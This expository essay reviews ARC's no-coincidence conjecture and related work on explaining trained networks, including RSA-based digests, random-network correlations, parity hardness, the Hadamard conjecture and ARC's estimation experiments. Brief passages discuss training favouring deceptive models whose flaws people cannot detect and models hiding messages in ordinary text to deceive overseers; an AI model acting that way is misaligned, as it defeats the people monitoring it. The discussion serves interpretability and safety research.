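Aaronson reports a question from Eric Neyman of ARC about how far one can condense a training record. Let f be an efficient function that maps m bits to n bits, where m might be n². The input x represents the training data and randomness, and f(x) represents the trained model. Some properties depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only for someone who has x. Is there always an efficiently computable digest of x, with length proportional to n, that makes all those properties easy to compute?

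Aaronson proposes a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two n-bit primes, p and q, and choose a suitable number b. The training data is a whole number x with n² bits, and the trained model is the remainder when you divide bˣ by N. Anyone who has x can compute this quickly by repeated squaring. The properties of interest are the remainders when you divide cˣ by N, for other numbers c that share no factor with N.

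For example, if p = 3, q = 11 and b = 2, then N is 33, and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps. Only the last digit of x therefore matters, so if x is 1234, the model is the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.

For c = 5, the remainders also repeat every ten steps, so 5¹²³⁴ and 5⁴ = 625 both have the remainder 31. The model determines this answer, because 2ˣ has the remainder 16 only when x ends in 4. The last digit of x is therefore a perfect digest, from which you can compute the remainder of cˣ for every allowed c.

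For larger primes, Aaronson's digest is the remainder when you divide x by (p − 1)(q − 1). It has at most about 2n bits, where x has n². (In the toy case this means dividing by 20, though 10 is enough. Aaronson calls b a generator of all the allowed remainders, which doesn't exist when N is the product of two different odd primes. A b whose powers take as long as possible to repeat works instead.)

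The digest is easy to compute if you know p and q. Computing it without them would let you factor N, because subtracting the digest from a large x gives a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1), which you can use to factor N efficiently. Aaronson doesn't see how to compute any other digest of similar length that works for every c without factoring N, but nobody has proved that it's impossible.

A quantum computer could factor N and so compute the digest. Geoffroy Couteau suggested an alternative based on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In his version, the trained model is an encryption of a secret key and a short fingerprint of x made with that key. The key and fingerprint would be a short digest, but finding them would require breaking the encryption.

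Aaronson is concerned that someone must choose the key and keep it secret, whereas a full record of a real training run should include it. His example avoids this problem because one can pick a random N without anyone knowing its factors.

Even a proven counterexample of this kind wouldn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because a short digest exists in Aaronson's example and the difficulty is in computing it. The counterexample also wouldn't directly refute train and explain, which only requires the estimator to do as well as sampling. Sampling wouldn't reveal the remainder of cˣ either, because it only involves running a network that stores the remainder of bˣ.

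The example would matter more for ARC's larger ambition of answering questions that sampling can't. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that an explanation of a chess network should let us estimate how often the network wins from a given position with less computation than playing out the games. The estimate should also fall in positions where the network would choose not to play well. To serve as such an explanation, a condensed training record would have to make these facts easy to compute.

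### Models whose early training nobody recorded

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that ARC could start building an explanation early enough in training. During pretraining, when a language model first learns to predict text, ARC would have to explain why the model predicts well, in a form general enough that later training could turn it into an explanation of any specific behavior. Matolcsi thinks this is possible in theory, since pretraining gives the model abilities that are just as general, but he finds it daunting.

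He also asks what would happen if ARC finished its method, took it to an AI lab, and learned that the lab was only further training a base model from 2024, so ARC had missed the start of training. As Matolcsi understood it, this could be fatal to the plan, and ARC might have to ask the lab to train a new model from scratch.

If the lab had kept an exact record, it could instead repeat the original training with ARC's monitor running, at about the original cost. People who download an open-weight model usually can't do this. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K2's weights but not the 34 terabytes of text used to train the model.

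## Whether a refutation would forecast opaque trained networks

Dunbar and Aaronson write that a refutation of the conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, expects the most ambitious versions of the no-coincidence principle to fail, but thinks realistic systems could still be tractable. Stephen Wolfram, known for his work on simple programs with complex behavior, doesn't expect trained networks to have general explanations, for reasons that don't depend on the conjecture.

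### What "common" would take

A refutation only needs each verifier to miss one circuit with property P at each of infinitely many sizes. At n = 100, specifying one of the possible circuits takes about 15 million bits, so a verifier could miss a billion of them without inscrutable circuits being common.

A refutation of the third grade would mean that unexplained circuits are common, making up most of those with property P. But nobody makes an AI model by picking a reversible circuit at random from those with P. Showing that inscrutable networks are common would take a refutation of the fourth grade, which concerns networks with random weights, and showing it for AI models would take one of the fifth. A refutation of the first grade would show none of this, which is why ARC makes an exception for errors in its formal statement.

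A reader of ARC's post suggested that ARC try to show that its conjecture implies, or is equivalent to, what ARC wants to know about neural networks. That implication would make a proof of the conjecture useful. For a refutation to show that networks are not explainable, the converse would have to hold: if networks are explainable, the conjecture is true. Nobody has shown the implication in either direction.

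A refutation for circuits can't be extended to neural networks just by converting an unexplained circuit into a network that does the same thing. Such a conversion is always possible, but a verifier for networks could recognize weights that imitate logic gates and accept every network built that way, since random weights almost never look like that. The network would then count as explained even though the original circuit does not.

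How much a refutation should change your mind also depends on why you thought networks were explainable. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano relies mainly on people's record of explaining surprising computations, and he thinks machine learning systems differ from other computations only in being more complex. A contrived circuit that no verifier accepts would leave this record intact, but it would show that explaining nearly everything people have tried to explain doesn't mean everything can be explained. ARC would then need some other reason to think trained networks are explainable.

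### Inscrutable by default

Aaronson is skeptical of the conjecture. He describes it as a problem of telling apart two kinds of neural network, each with 2n input bits and n outputs. In the first kind, the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. In the second, every input makes at least one output positive. He suggests imagining that the AI kills all humans if every output is negative, which makes the second kind safe. A single input that makes every output negative proves that a network is unsafe. The conjecture is that a safe network also has short evidence of its safety, enough for about 99% confidence. Aaronson suspects that when a network meets this unlikely safety condition, the "default" might be that it does so for a totally inscrutable reason.

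He doesn't argue for this guess, but we can test it by supposing that two of the output neurons have exactly opposite weights. Whenever one gives a negative output, the other gives a positive one, so the outputs can never all be negative. The advice only has to name the two neurons. Random weights won't cancel exactly, but if each of the n pairs of weights cancels to about 3n binary digits, that should be close enough for all 2²ⁿ inputs. The chance of this is roughly 2^(−3n²). If the outputs for different inputs were independent, the chance of having the property by pure luck would be about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 20, the chance of close enough cancellation is about 10⁻³⁶¹, while the chance of having the property by pure luck is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

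So nearly all the random-weight networks with this property have it because of some structure. Aaronson could still be right, because the most common structures might be impossible to describe briefly. But those structures would have to outnumber all the simple ones, and the opposite pair is unlikely to be the most common simple structure.

### When the question makes sense for neural networks

The conjecture is only interesting if the property is improbable. Suppose a random network ignores its input, so that each of its n outputs is always positive or always negative, with equal probability. It has the property unless all n outputs are negative, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Almost every such network therefore has the property, and a complete verifier would have to accept almost all of them. For the property to be rare, different inputs have to give nearly independent outputs, because then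 each input is a separate chance to fail.

Dunbar and Aaronson work out when this happens by comparing two inputs layer by layer. They measure the similarity of the resulting signals by a number k, which is 1 for identical signals and 0 for unrelated ones. They choose the spread of the random weights so that the signals neither grow nor shrink on average. If the network is very wide, the similarity after the next layer depends only on the current one:

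C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / M

Here M is the average squared value of the activation function (the function each neuron applies) over bell-curve inputs. The numbers a₀, a₁ and so on are the coefficients of the activation function when it is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to the bell curve. The first coefficient, a₀, is the function's average over the same inputs.

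If two signals have similarity k = 0, their similarity after the next layer is a₀²/M, so they stay unrelated only if the average a₀ is zero. The coefficients of the powers of k in C(k) add up to 1 because identical signals stay identical. If a₀ is zero and the function isn't linear, some of that total belongs to k² or higher powers, so C(k) is smaller than k for any k between 0 and 1, and the similarity shrinks exponentially with depth.

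ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Two unrelated signals have a similarity of 0.32 one layer later, 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. If you subtract 1/√(2π) from the function, the average becomes zero. A similarity of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over the next three layers. (Aaronson's write-up of his talk has 1/√π, which is a slip.)

Inputs that are nearly the same take more layers to separate. If two inputs differ in one of their 1,000 entries, their similarity starts at 0.998, and the shifted ReLU needs about 20 layers to bring it down to 0.5. The number of layers needed grows like the logarithm of the number of entries, and Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture uses networks whose depth grows at that rate.

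The formula for C(k) is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a network of finite width n, terms of order 1/n also relate the outputs, and these terms can grow with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson estimate that for most activation functions, the width has to grow exponentially with the depth to keep these terms small enough. If the width had to double with each layer, a network with 39 layers, like the main part of AlphaZero, would need to be about 550 billion neurons wide, whereas AlphaZero's layers have 256 channels.

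Even with enough width for that, the dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of the width. Gay and colleagues proved that this dependence is exponentially small for reversible circuits, which makes it possible to prove that property P is rare. For Aaronson's networks, which have 2n input bits, the same proof would need the error for each pair of inputs to be well below 2⁻²ⁿ. Dunbar and Aaronson say this may require exponentially large width.

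Nobody has proved that the property the conjecture treats as improbable is in fact improbable for random networks of a realistic shape. If it isn't, the network version is false because too many random networks have the property. That would be a refutation of the first grade and no reason to worry about AI models. The theorem also leaves out inputs that are exact opposites, which the conjecture includes. With tanh neurons and no constant terms, opposite inputs give opposite outputs, but this barely changes the odds. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true.

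Typical random networks are fairly easy to analyze if they are wide. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating their average output by passing an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. But a refutation of the fourth grade would concern the extremely rare random networks that have the improbable property, and success with typical networks is little evidence about those.

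### A version for transformers

A reader of ARC's post proposed a version closer to practice, about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In this version, a computable process generates random text with real regularities, and a transformer has the property if its average loss is low when it predicts this text. The verifier must accept every transformer with this property, given the right advice, and must reject 99% of random transformers whatever the advice.

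A verifier can tell a good transformer from a random one by testing it on a few inputs. This can't prove that the average loss isn't low, but the verifier doesn't need a proof. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, a random transformer does about as well as guessing, which gives a loss of 17 bits per token, while a good one might have a loss of 3. Ten thousand test tokens are plenty to tell these apart.

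The only complication is that the proposed verifier can't use randomness, so it would need pseudorandom test inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that suitable ones exist, so this version is very likely true, with a verifier that needs no advice. But its truth would not be evidence about whether anyone can explain a transformer. ARC's first draft had the same problem.

### Computational irreducibility

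Another reader of ARC's post doubted the whole principle, arguing that most true statements in mathematics are true for no reason beyond "we checked". He took this view from Wolfram, who calls a computation irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it does is to run it step by step.

Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), applies the idea to training. One of his models is a cellular automaton, a row of colored cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. With three colors there are 27 combinations, so a rule is a list of 27 colors. Wolfram wanted a rule whose pattern dies out after exactly 40 steps. He started with a rule that does nothing, changed one color in the list at random, kept the change unless it moved the lifetime further from 40, and repeated this until the lifetime was 40.

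Different runs gave different rules. In the pictures, none of them seems to follow a plan an engineer would design, and they look as if they just happen to last 40 steps. Wolfram got similar results in grids where each cell could use a different rule, including some that learned a simple numerical function. In one case he could build an easy solution by hand by putting a single cell of a different type in the right place, but the random search normally didn't find it. He compares a trained system to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is which stones were available.

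He concludes that we can't expect a general account of how a machine learning system works. He allows for "pockets" of reducibility, regularities that have short descriptions, but there is no guarantee that they will include what we want to know. He also thinks that forcing networks to be understandable would make them much less powerful.

Wolfram means an explanation that a person can follow as a story, which ARC doesn't require. The rules he found all have short explanations in ARC's sense. A computer can check that a pattern lasts for exactly 40 steps by running it for 40 steps, and a record of the run would serve as advice. Tracing works here because there is only one starting pattern, but it doesn't work for property P at n = 100, which concerns 2²⁰⁰ inputs. If Wolfram is right about trained networks, human-readable interpretability has a serious problem, but his examples aren't evidence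 for any grade of refutation.

Hilton replied to the reader with the counting argument ARC uses to decide which coincidences need a reason. Wolfram's cellular automata have 3²⁷ possible rules, or about 7.6 trillion, so it is no surprise that some last exactly 40 steps, and by ARC's standard this coincidence doesn't need a reason.

The reader still objected that whatever system ARC uses for heuristic arguments, there will be true statements it can't reach, as Gödel showed for proofs, and that these will look like coincidences. But an unreachable truth counts against the conjecture only if it is also wildly improbable. The reader's example was a program 15,000 bits long that has run for 15,000 steps without stopping and may never stop. There are 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, and a great many of them never stop, so it would need no special explanation if this one didn't either.

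The same count suggests which facts about a language model need a reason. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has weights that take up 1.7 × 10¹³ bits, and its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Suppose its predictions can encode that text in 3 bits per token, when guessing would take 17. That saves about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ bits. If the text had been random, even the luckiest choice of weights could hardly have saved more than 1.7 × 10¹³ bits, because that is all the weights can store. The saving would be about 13 times larger than that, so the low loss is not a coincidence. But a model that answers millions of questions will give some one-in-a-thousand answers for no reason. Wolfram could be right about many such details while ARC is right about the loss.

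### Failure at the extremes

Vaintrob left ARC thinking that its idea of combining logic and statistics in one formal system was mistaken. He changed his mind after a conversation with Aaronson, and now thinks the no-coincidence principle points to an interesting missing theory. He still thinks that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle is almost certainly false or unprovable, because of either logic or cryptography.

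His example from logic is a circuit that always outputs 0 because part of it searches for exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis and never finds any. Fully explaining the output requires knowing that the hypothesis is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. By Gödel's theorem, some similar statements are true but have no proof. His example from cryptography is a circuit that behaves as it does for a good reason, but you can't even guess the reason without a secret key.

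Neither example refutes ARC's conjecture. The advice doesn't have to be a proof, so a verifier can accept every circuit that searches for exceptions to some plausible rule, as long as such circuits are rare among random ones. The secret key can be part of the advice. If the conjecture is false, it is probably false for another reason.

More importantly, Vaintrob claims that such failures needn't matter much. No general method can solve all equations in whole numbers, because such equations can encode any logical statement, but number theorists have still developed useful techniques for the equations they care about. Many other problems that are intractable in the worst case are also manageable in practice. Of the five grades, he expects something like the second to be true and hopes that the fifth is false.

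The comparison with number theory only helps if trained networks resemble the equations that people can solve. Vaintrob himself doubts that heuristic arguments will be much use against a model that deceives people by cryptographic means, such as hiding messages in ordinary text, although they might catch earlier signs of this during training. The systems that matter most for safety may therefore be the least like ordinary cases.

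### What gradient descent can reach

The conjecture covers every circuit with property P, however it was found. Trained networks are found by gradient descent, which reaches only some of the networks that would do a given job.

The best-studied example is parity. A parity function computes whether the number of 1s among a particular set of its input bits is odd or even. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of m bits exactly with m + 1 neurons. Finding the set from examples is also easy, because each example gives a linear equation, and with d input bits, roughly d examples are enough to solve for the set. But gradient descent fails to learn parities even when d is moderately large.

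The usual explanation is that there are 2ᵈ parity functions on d bits, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. Gradient descent uses averages over many inputs, and these averages are almost the same whichever parity is the target. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that any method relying on slightly inaccurate averages must fail on some parity. His result doesn't rule out that a particular parity, such as the one that uses all d bits, is easy.

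Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, closed this gap for one simple type of network, which has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They proved that when these networks start with random weights and learn by gradient descent with random noise added at each step, they fail to learn any particular parity that involves enough bits. For example, if a network of 10,000 neurons trains on a parity of 3,000 bits for a million steps, with noise of standard deviation 1, then with near certainty the correlation between its output and the right answer stays below 10⁻⁷², compared with 1 for a perfect network.

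The reason is that the gradient is exponentially small for almost all weights. It is much larger at some special weights, for example where a neuron weighs all the relevant bits equally, but a random start is extremely unlikely to land near them. The noise therefore overwhelms the gradient, and the weights move at random. The proof depends on this kind of network and starting point. Shoshani and Shamir note that earlier work implies that gradient descent can learn any parity in a network specially constructed to solve linear equations.

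*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can fail on such functions without getting stuck in bad solutions that small steps can't improve. The paper studies tree tensor networks, a simplified model that combines its inputs in a tree and can compute parities. It proves that, for any target such a network can represent, every local minimum of the loss with the smallest possible weights is also a global minimum. The difficulty comes from nearly flat regions of the loss. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, there is a way down, but the slope is so slight that finding it can take exponentially long.

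Because networks do learn practical targets, Furman and colleagues infer that these targets must share some property that the hardest targets lack. This makes a refutation weaker evidence that trained networks are opaque, since it might depend entirely on circuits that no training process would find.

It also weakens the step from the fourth grade of refutation to the fifth. Training can be very different from a random draw from all the networks that fit the data, though some people think of it as roughly that. Drawing random networks until one fitted enough examples of a parity would eventually produce one that computes it, but gradient descent doesn't find one. If training were roughly a random draw, trained networks would be typical of random-weight networks with the same property, so if most of those were inscrutable, most trained networks would be too.

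But none of this shows that the networks gradient descent does find are easy to explain. Parity is hard to learn but takes one sentence to explain, so the two kinds of difficulty are different, and some networks could be easy to learn but hard to explain. The theorems are about which functions training can learn, while opacity depends on how the network computes them. Wolfram's search, for example, missed the simple solution and found complicated ones that did the same job.

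Training can also select for networks that are harder to understand. An Alignment Research Center researcher points out that training heavily optimizes a model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us. A random circuit isn't optimized this way. If a deceptive model scored well in training because people couldn't detect the deception, gradient descent would favor networks whose flaws are hard to find, and those could be much more opaque than a typical network that does the same task.

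### Averages, sizes and facts

Property P allows no exceptions among 2²ⁿ inputs, while a trained network's low loss is an average. An explanation of an average can be approximate and can ignore inputs that are rare enough. For some circuits, there might be a simple explanation of why exceptions to P are very rare, but none of why there are no exceptions at all. These circuits could refute the conjecture without showing that a trained network's low loss has no explanation, so a refutation is weaker evidence about ordinary performance than it seems.

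This is less reassuring for safety, because "the model never does anything catastrophic" resembles property P much more than low loss does. Training can't select for such a property directly if failures are too rare to show up in training. If a network did have such a property, it would be a by-product of something else that training selected for, and a refutation would remove one reason to think we could always identify that cause.

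The conjecture also concerns the limit of ever larger circuits, whereas every AI model has a fixed size. Suppose some circuits of size s need advice of length s^(1 + 0.01 log₂ s). That length eventually exceeds every polynomial in s, so the conjecture would be false. But for a circuit with a trillion gates, the exponent is only about 1.4, and the advice would be about 60,000 times as long as the circuit. The conjecture allows advice of length s², which would be a trillion times as long as the circuit. A refutation would therefore need to include numerical bounds before we could learn much from it about models of a given size, and an asymptotic theorem might not include any.

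Finally, trained networks contain facts about the world, unlike the conjecture's circuits. Analyzing a network's weights won't reveal why "Obama" follows "Barack", because the reason is historical. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, worried about which facts an explanation should account for and which it can take as given. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. An explanation that made the connection would be better in one sense, but looking for it could take far more work than training the model.

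Christiano has more recently answered that only facts about the data should be taken as given, and everything a network computes from them should have an explanation. For example, if a chess network is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to predict this from the network and its opponent, more accurately than by playing out some games. He thinks ARC can distinguish facts about the data from what the network computes by preferring simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely when asked to" is about as complicated as the model itself.

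If he is wrong about this, large language models could be hard to explain even if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, it will be because of circuits that have no training data, so a refutation wouldn't tell us whether a language model is hard to explain because of the facts it contains.

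## What small circuits and trained networks show so far

Before ARC settled on reversible circuits, it tested the no-coincidence principle on a simpler problem, counting triangles in graphs, and proved that the principle holds there.

A random graph has three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with the same small probability p, which shrinks like 1/√n as n grows. A triangle is three points, one from each group, all joined to each other. For n = 10,000 and p = 1/100, there are a trillion possible triangles, each with a one in a million chance of appearing, so the graph should have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand.

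ARC counts a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it has at least about n^(1.75 + ε) triangles for some fixed ε > 0, while the expected number grows only like n^1.5. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, this excess would be too unlikely to occur by chance in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs.

A polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles, so ARC limited the running time to grow in proportion to the number of edges, and proved that a verifier exists within this limit. Given suitable advice, it accepts every large enough graph with this many triangles, and the share of random graphs that any advice can make it accept shrinks to zero as the graphs grow.

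One way to prove this is to write the edges between two groups as a grid of 0s and 1s and subtract p from every entry. By a standard inequality for matrices, a large surplus of triangles requires a strong pattern in the resulting grid, such as a cluster of points with far more edges between them than expected by chance. In a typical random graph with n = 10,000, the patterns are too weak to allow more than about 22 million triangles. A graph with more triangles must have an unusual number of edges or an unusually strong pattern. The advice can give each point a weight for how strongly it belongs to the pattern, and the verifier can measure the pattern's strength in one pass over the edges.

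ARC considers this a fairly uninteresting reason for the principle to hold, because the setting is too simple. One kind of structure accounts for every large surplus of triangles, whereas a circuit can carry out any computation. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons, in graphs whose groups form a ring, and to permanents. A matrix's permanent is its determinant without the minus signs, and computing it exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP. So a quantity can be infeasible to compute even though its surprising values have short explanations.

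### Small circuits with property P

A reader of ARC's post asked why there should be a short explanation for a circuit picked at random from all those with n layers and property P. ARC replied that it had generated small circuits this way and the reason for P was obvious from looking at them. It didn't say how many circuits it had examined or how large they were.

A rough count supports this. A circuit has property P whenever one of its last n wires always comes out flipped, regardless of the other wires. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 1,152 either always flip a given wire or always leave it alone, which is 1 in 35. In a circuit with n layers, the chance that one of the last n wires meets only such gates and comes out flipped is about (n/2) × 35⁻ⁿ. For n = 5, that is 1 in 21 million, while the chance that a random shuffle has P is about 1 in 200 trillion. Nearly all circuits of this size with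 P should therefore have it because of some structure, and an always-flipped wire is one common kind that is easy to see.

This is mild evidence against a refutation of the third grade, in which most circuits with P are unexplained. But a circuit with n = 5 and five layers has only 25 gates, too few for much structure that is hard to find. Larger circuits allow many more kinds of structure, and nobody knows whether the simple kinds remain the most common. As circuits grow, those with P also quickly become too rare to find by trial and error.

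The experiments provide even less evidence about a refutation of the second grade, which requires only rare exceptions, because a small random sample would almost certainly miss them.

### The Hadamard conjecture

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, considers the Hadamard conjecture a worrying potential counterexample to the no-coincidence principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For example, the rows ++++, ++−−, +−+− and +−−+ form a Hadamard matrix of order 4. Any order above 2 must be a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4.

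Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. Matolcsi writes that this more or less commits ARC to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. He thinks this is an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on.

By the most obvious heuristic argument, the Hadamard conjecture should be false. A grid of order 668 has 446,224 signs and 222,778 pairs of rows, and in a Hadamard matrix every pair must agree in exactly half of its places. Even after a correction for parity, a typical pair has only about a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. If you treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of order 668 is about 2^(−450,000).

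For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest multiple of 4 for which no Hadamard matrix of that order was known. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and two colleagues, working with Claude, announced matrices of order 668 and eleven other orders. Epoch AI's *open problems* list marks order 668 as solved by AI, and *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) verifies all twelve matrices. Mathematicians now have a Hadamard matrix for every multiple of 4 below 2000. Ninety-five orders up to 10,000 remain open, the smallest of which is 2396.

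Apart from a border four signs wide, the new matrix of order 668 consists of four sequences of 166 signs, repeated in a fixed layout. Its rows are orthogonal if the sequences meet 83 conditions, one for each distance by which you can shift a sequence against itself. By chance, each condition holds about 1 time in 16, so the probability that all of them hold is about 2⁻³³⁴. But there are 2⁶⁶⁴ ways to choose the signs, so you'd expect about 2³³⁰ solutions. Given the layout, it is not surprising that a solution exists, although finding one is still hard.

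This is a heuristic argument for order 668, but it doesn't extend to the whole conjecture. As the order grows, the number of conditions grows in proportion to the number of signs, and each condition becomes less likely to hold by chance. Above roughly order 170,000, you wouldn't expect any solutions with this layout, so the argument would need other layouts. Egan and colleagues list even a weaker claim as open, that Hadamard matrices exist at every order in some infinite sequence of evenly spaced multiples of 4.

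Alpöge's team published the matrices without saying how it had found them. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes checking the result on a phone with about 20 lines of code, but considers the missing explanation the most convincing criticism of the announcement.

Egan and colleagues recovered part of that explanation from the matrices. In five of the twelve, the sequences have an unusually flat frequency spectrum, meaning no frequency stands out. They estimate that at most one in 2⁵⁷ comparable solutions is as flat, and for one of the matrices at most one in 2¹⁴¹. They conclude that the search was probably restricted to sequences like these. This is an example of using the no-coincidence principle, because they inferred a likely reason from an outrageous coincidence. At order 668, however, the sequences look typical and show no sign of this restriction.

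Nobody has found a simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. For twenty years people could not find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, and the obstacle turned out to be their search methods. Even if the Hadamard conjecture never gets a simple explanation, the computational conjecture could still be true, because it concerns individual circuits rather than a statement about infinitely many matrices.

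### Estimates for random networks

For neural networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mechanistic estimates, which must not assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked. An ARC researcher illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. If 550 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and the other 450 score −1, a sampler would estimate an average of 0.1. A mechanistic estimator might assume that scores are balanced and unrelated to each other, so it would add up the 1,000 known scores, count the rest as zero, and divide by 2³⁰ to get about 0.0000001.

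If the scores were in fact related, this estimate could be badly wrong, and the estimator would need advice that explains the relationship.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies the same approach to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The weights are random, but the algorithm uses the particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

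The algorithm passes an approximate distribution from layer to layer, describing it by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the covariances, which measure how signals vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network n neurons wide, its mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ.

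ARC proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the algorithm can reach a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof applies when ε² is no larger than about 1/n² and each neuron applies a polynomial function.

ARC also tested the algorithm on networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the right answers. The most efficient versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. According to the theorem, they should beat sampling again in wider networks, but nobody knows if any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

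The advantage is especially large for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output of a network with four hidden layers would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the algorithm's error was under 30%. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the part of the algorithm that handles cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. These cumulants are much larger than the others, and without that part, the error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider. Someone who had only this weaker version might have mistaken its failure for evidence that part of the networks' behavior had no short explanation.

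Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also guide training. The researchers trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random once training starts.

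### Proofs about a trained network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small trained networks that people could already interpret. They trained 151 single-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

All 151 networks work in much the same way. They give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such small numbers.

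Gross and colleagues then tried to turn this explanation into proofs that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. They compared 102 proof strategies, measuring the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
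| Check the attention and copying parts separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to reduce the checks | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof that checks the parts separately is about four million times shorter than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof in the table is another sixteen times shorter, but its guaranteed accuracy is a further 25 points lower. Some other short proofs guarantee a uselessly low accuracy of about 0.0003%.

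The researchers also counted each proof's "unexplained dimensions", which measure how much of the network's behavior the proof leaves open. Checking every input leaves about 2³⁰ because it uses no understanding of the network. The two shorter proofs leave about 2¹⁴ and 2¹³. They rely on more understanding, but their guarantees are weaker because the explanation doesn't fit the weights exactly.

The details an explanation leaves out look like noise. A proof has to allow for the noise in different parts of the network combining in the most harmful way possible, and Gross and colleagues found that this worst case grows quickly even when the actual noise is small. Suppose 1,000 parts each shift an output by 1, up or down. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 32, but without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for a shift of 1,000.

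The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% therefore comes mostly from requiring a proof. A heuristic argument, which the conjecture's verifier may accept, could assume that the errors are unrelated. This assumption needs care in safety work. The Alignment Research Center researcher wants to break a network into pieces that can't combine to produce deception, which could happen even when each piece looks harmless.

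### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller trained networks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand language models completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, without success.

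ARC treats an explanation of a network's accuracy as a mechanistic estimate of that accuracy. It compares the estimate with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. It also uses a method it calls surprise accounting, which adds up how surprising the steps of the explanation are and how surprising the accuracy still is given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights.

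The simplest network ARC discusses has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It is wrong on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. ARC divided the inputs into six regions, and within each region the difference between the network's two outputs is a multiple of one number minus a multiple of the other. In four regions, checking which multiplier is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, the multipliers are equal to about 1 part in 2,048, and the small remaining difference accounts for the errors.

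The checks on the signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits of surprise. Comparing the weightings in the four easy regions adds 4 bits, and the near-equality of the weightings in the other two regions adds about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly what training needed to find such a network, so ARC is fairly comfortable saying it fully understands this one.

The 32-weight network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. An explanation that checked every region would already be too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling.

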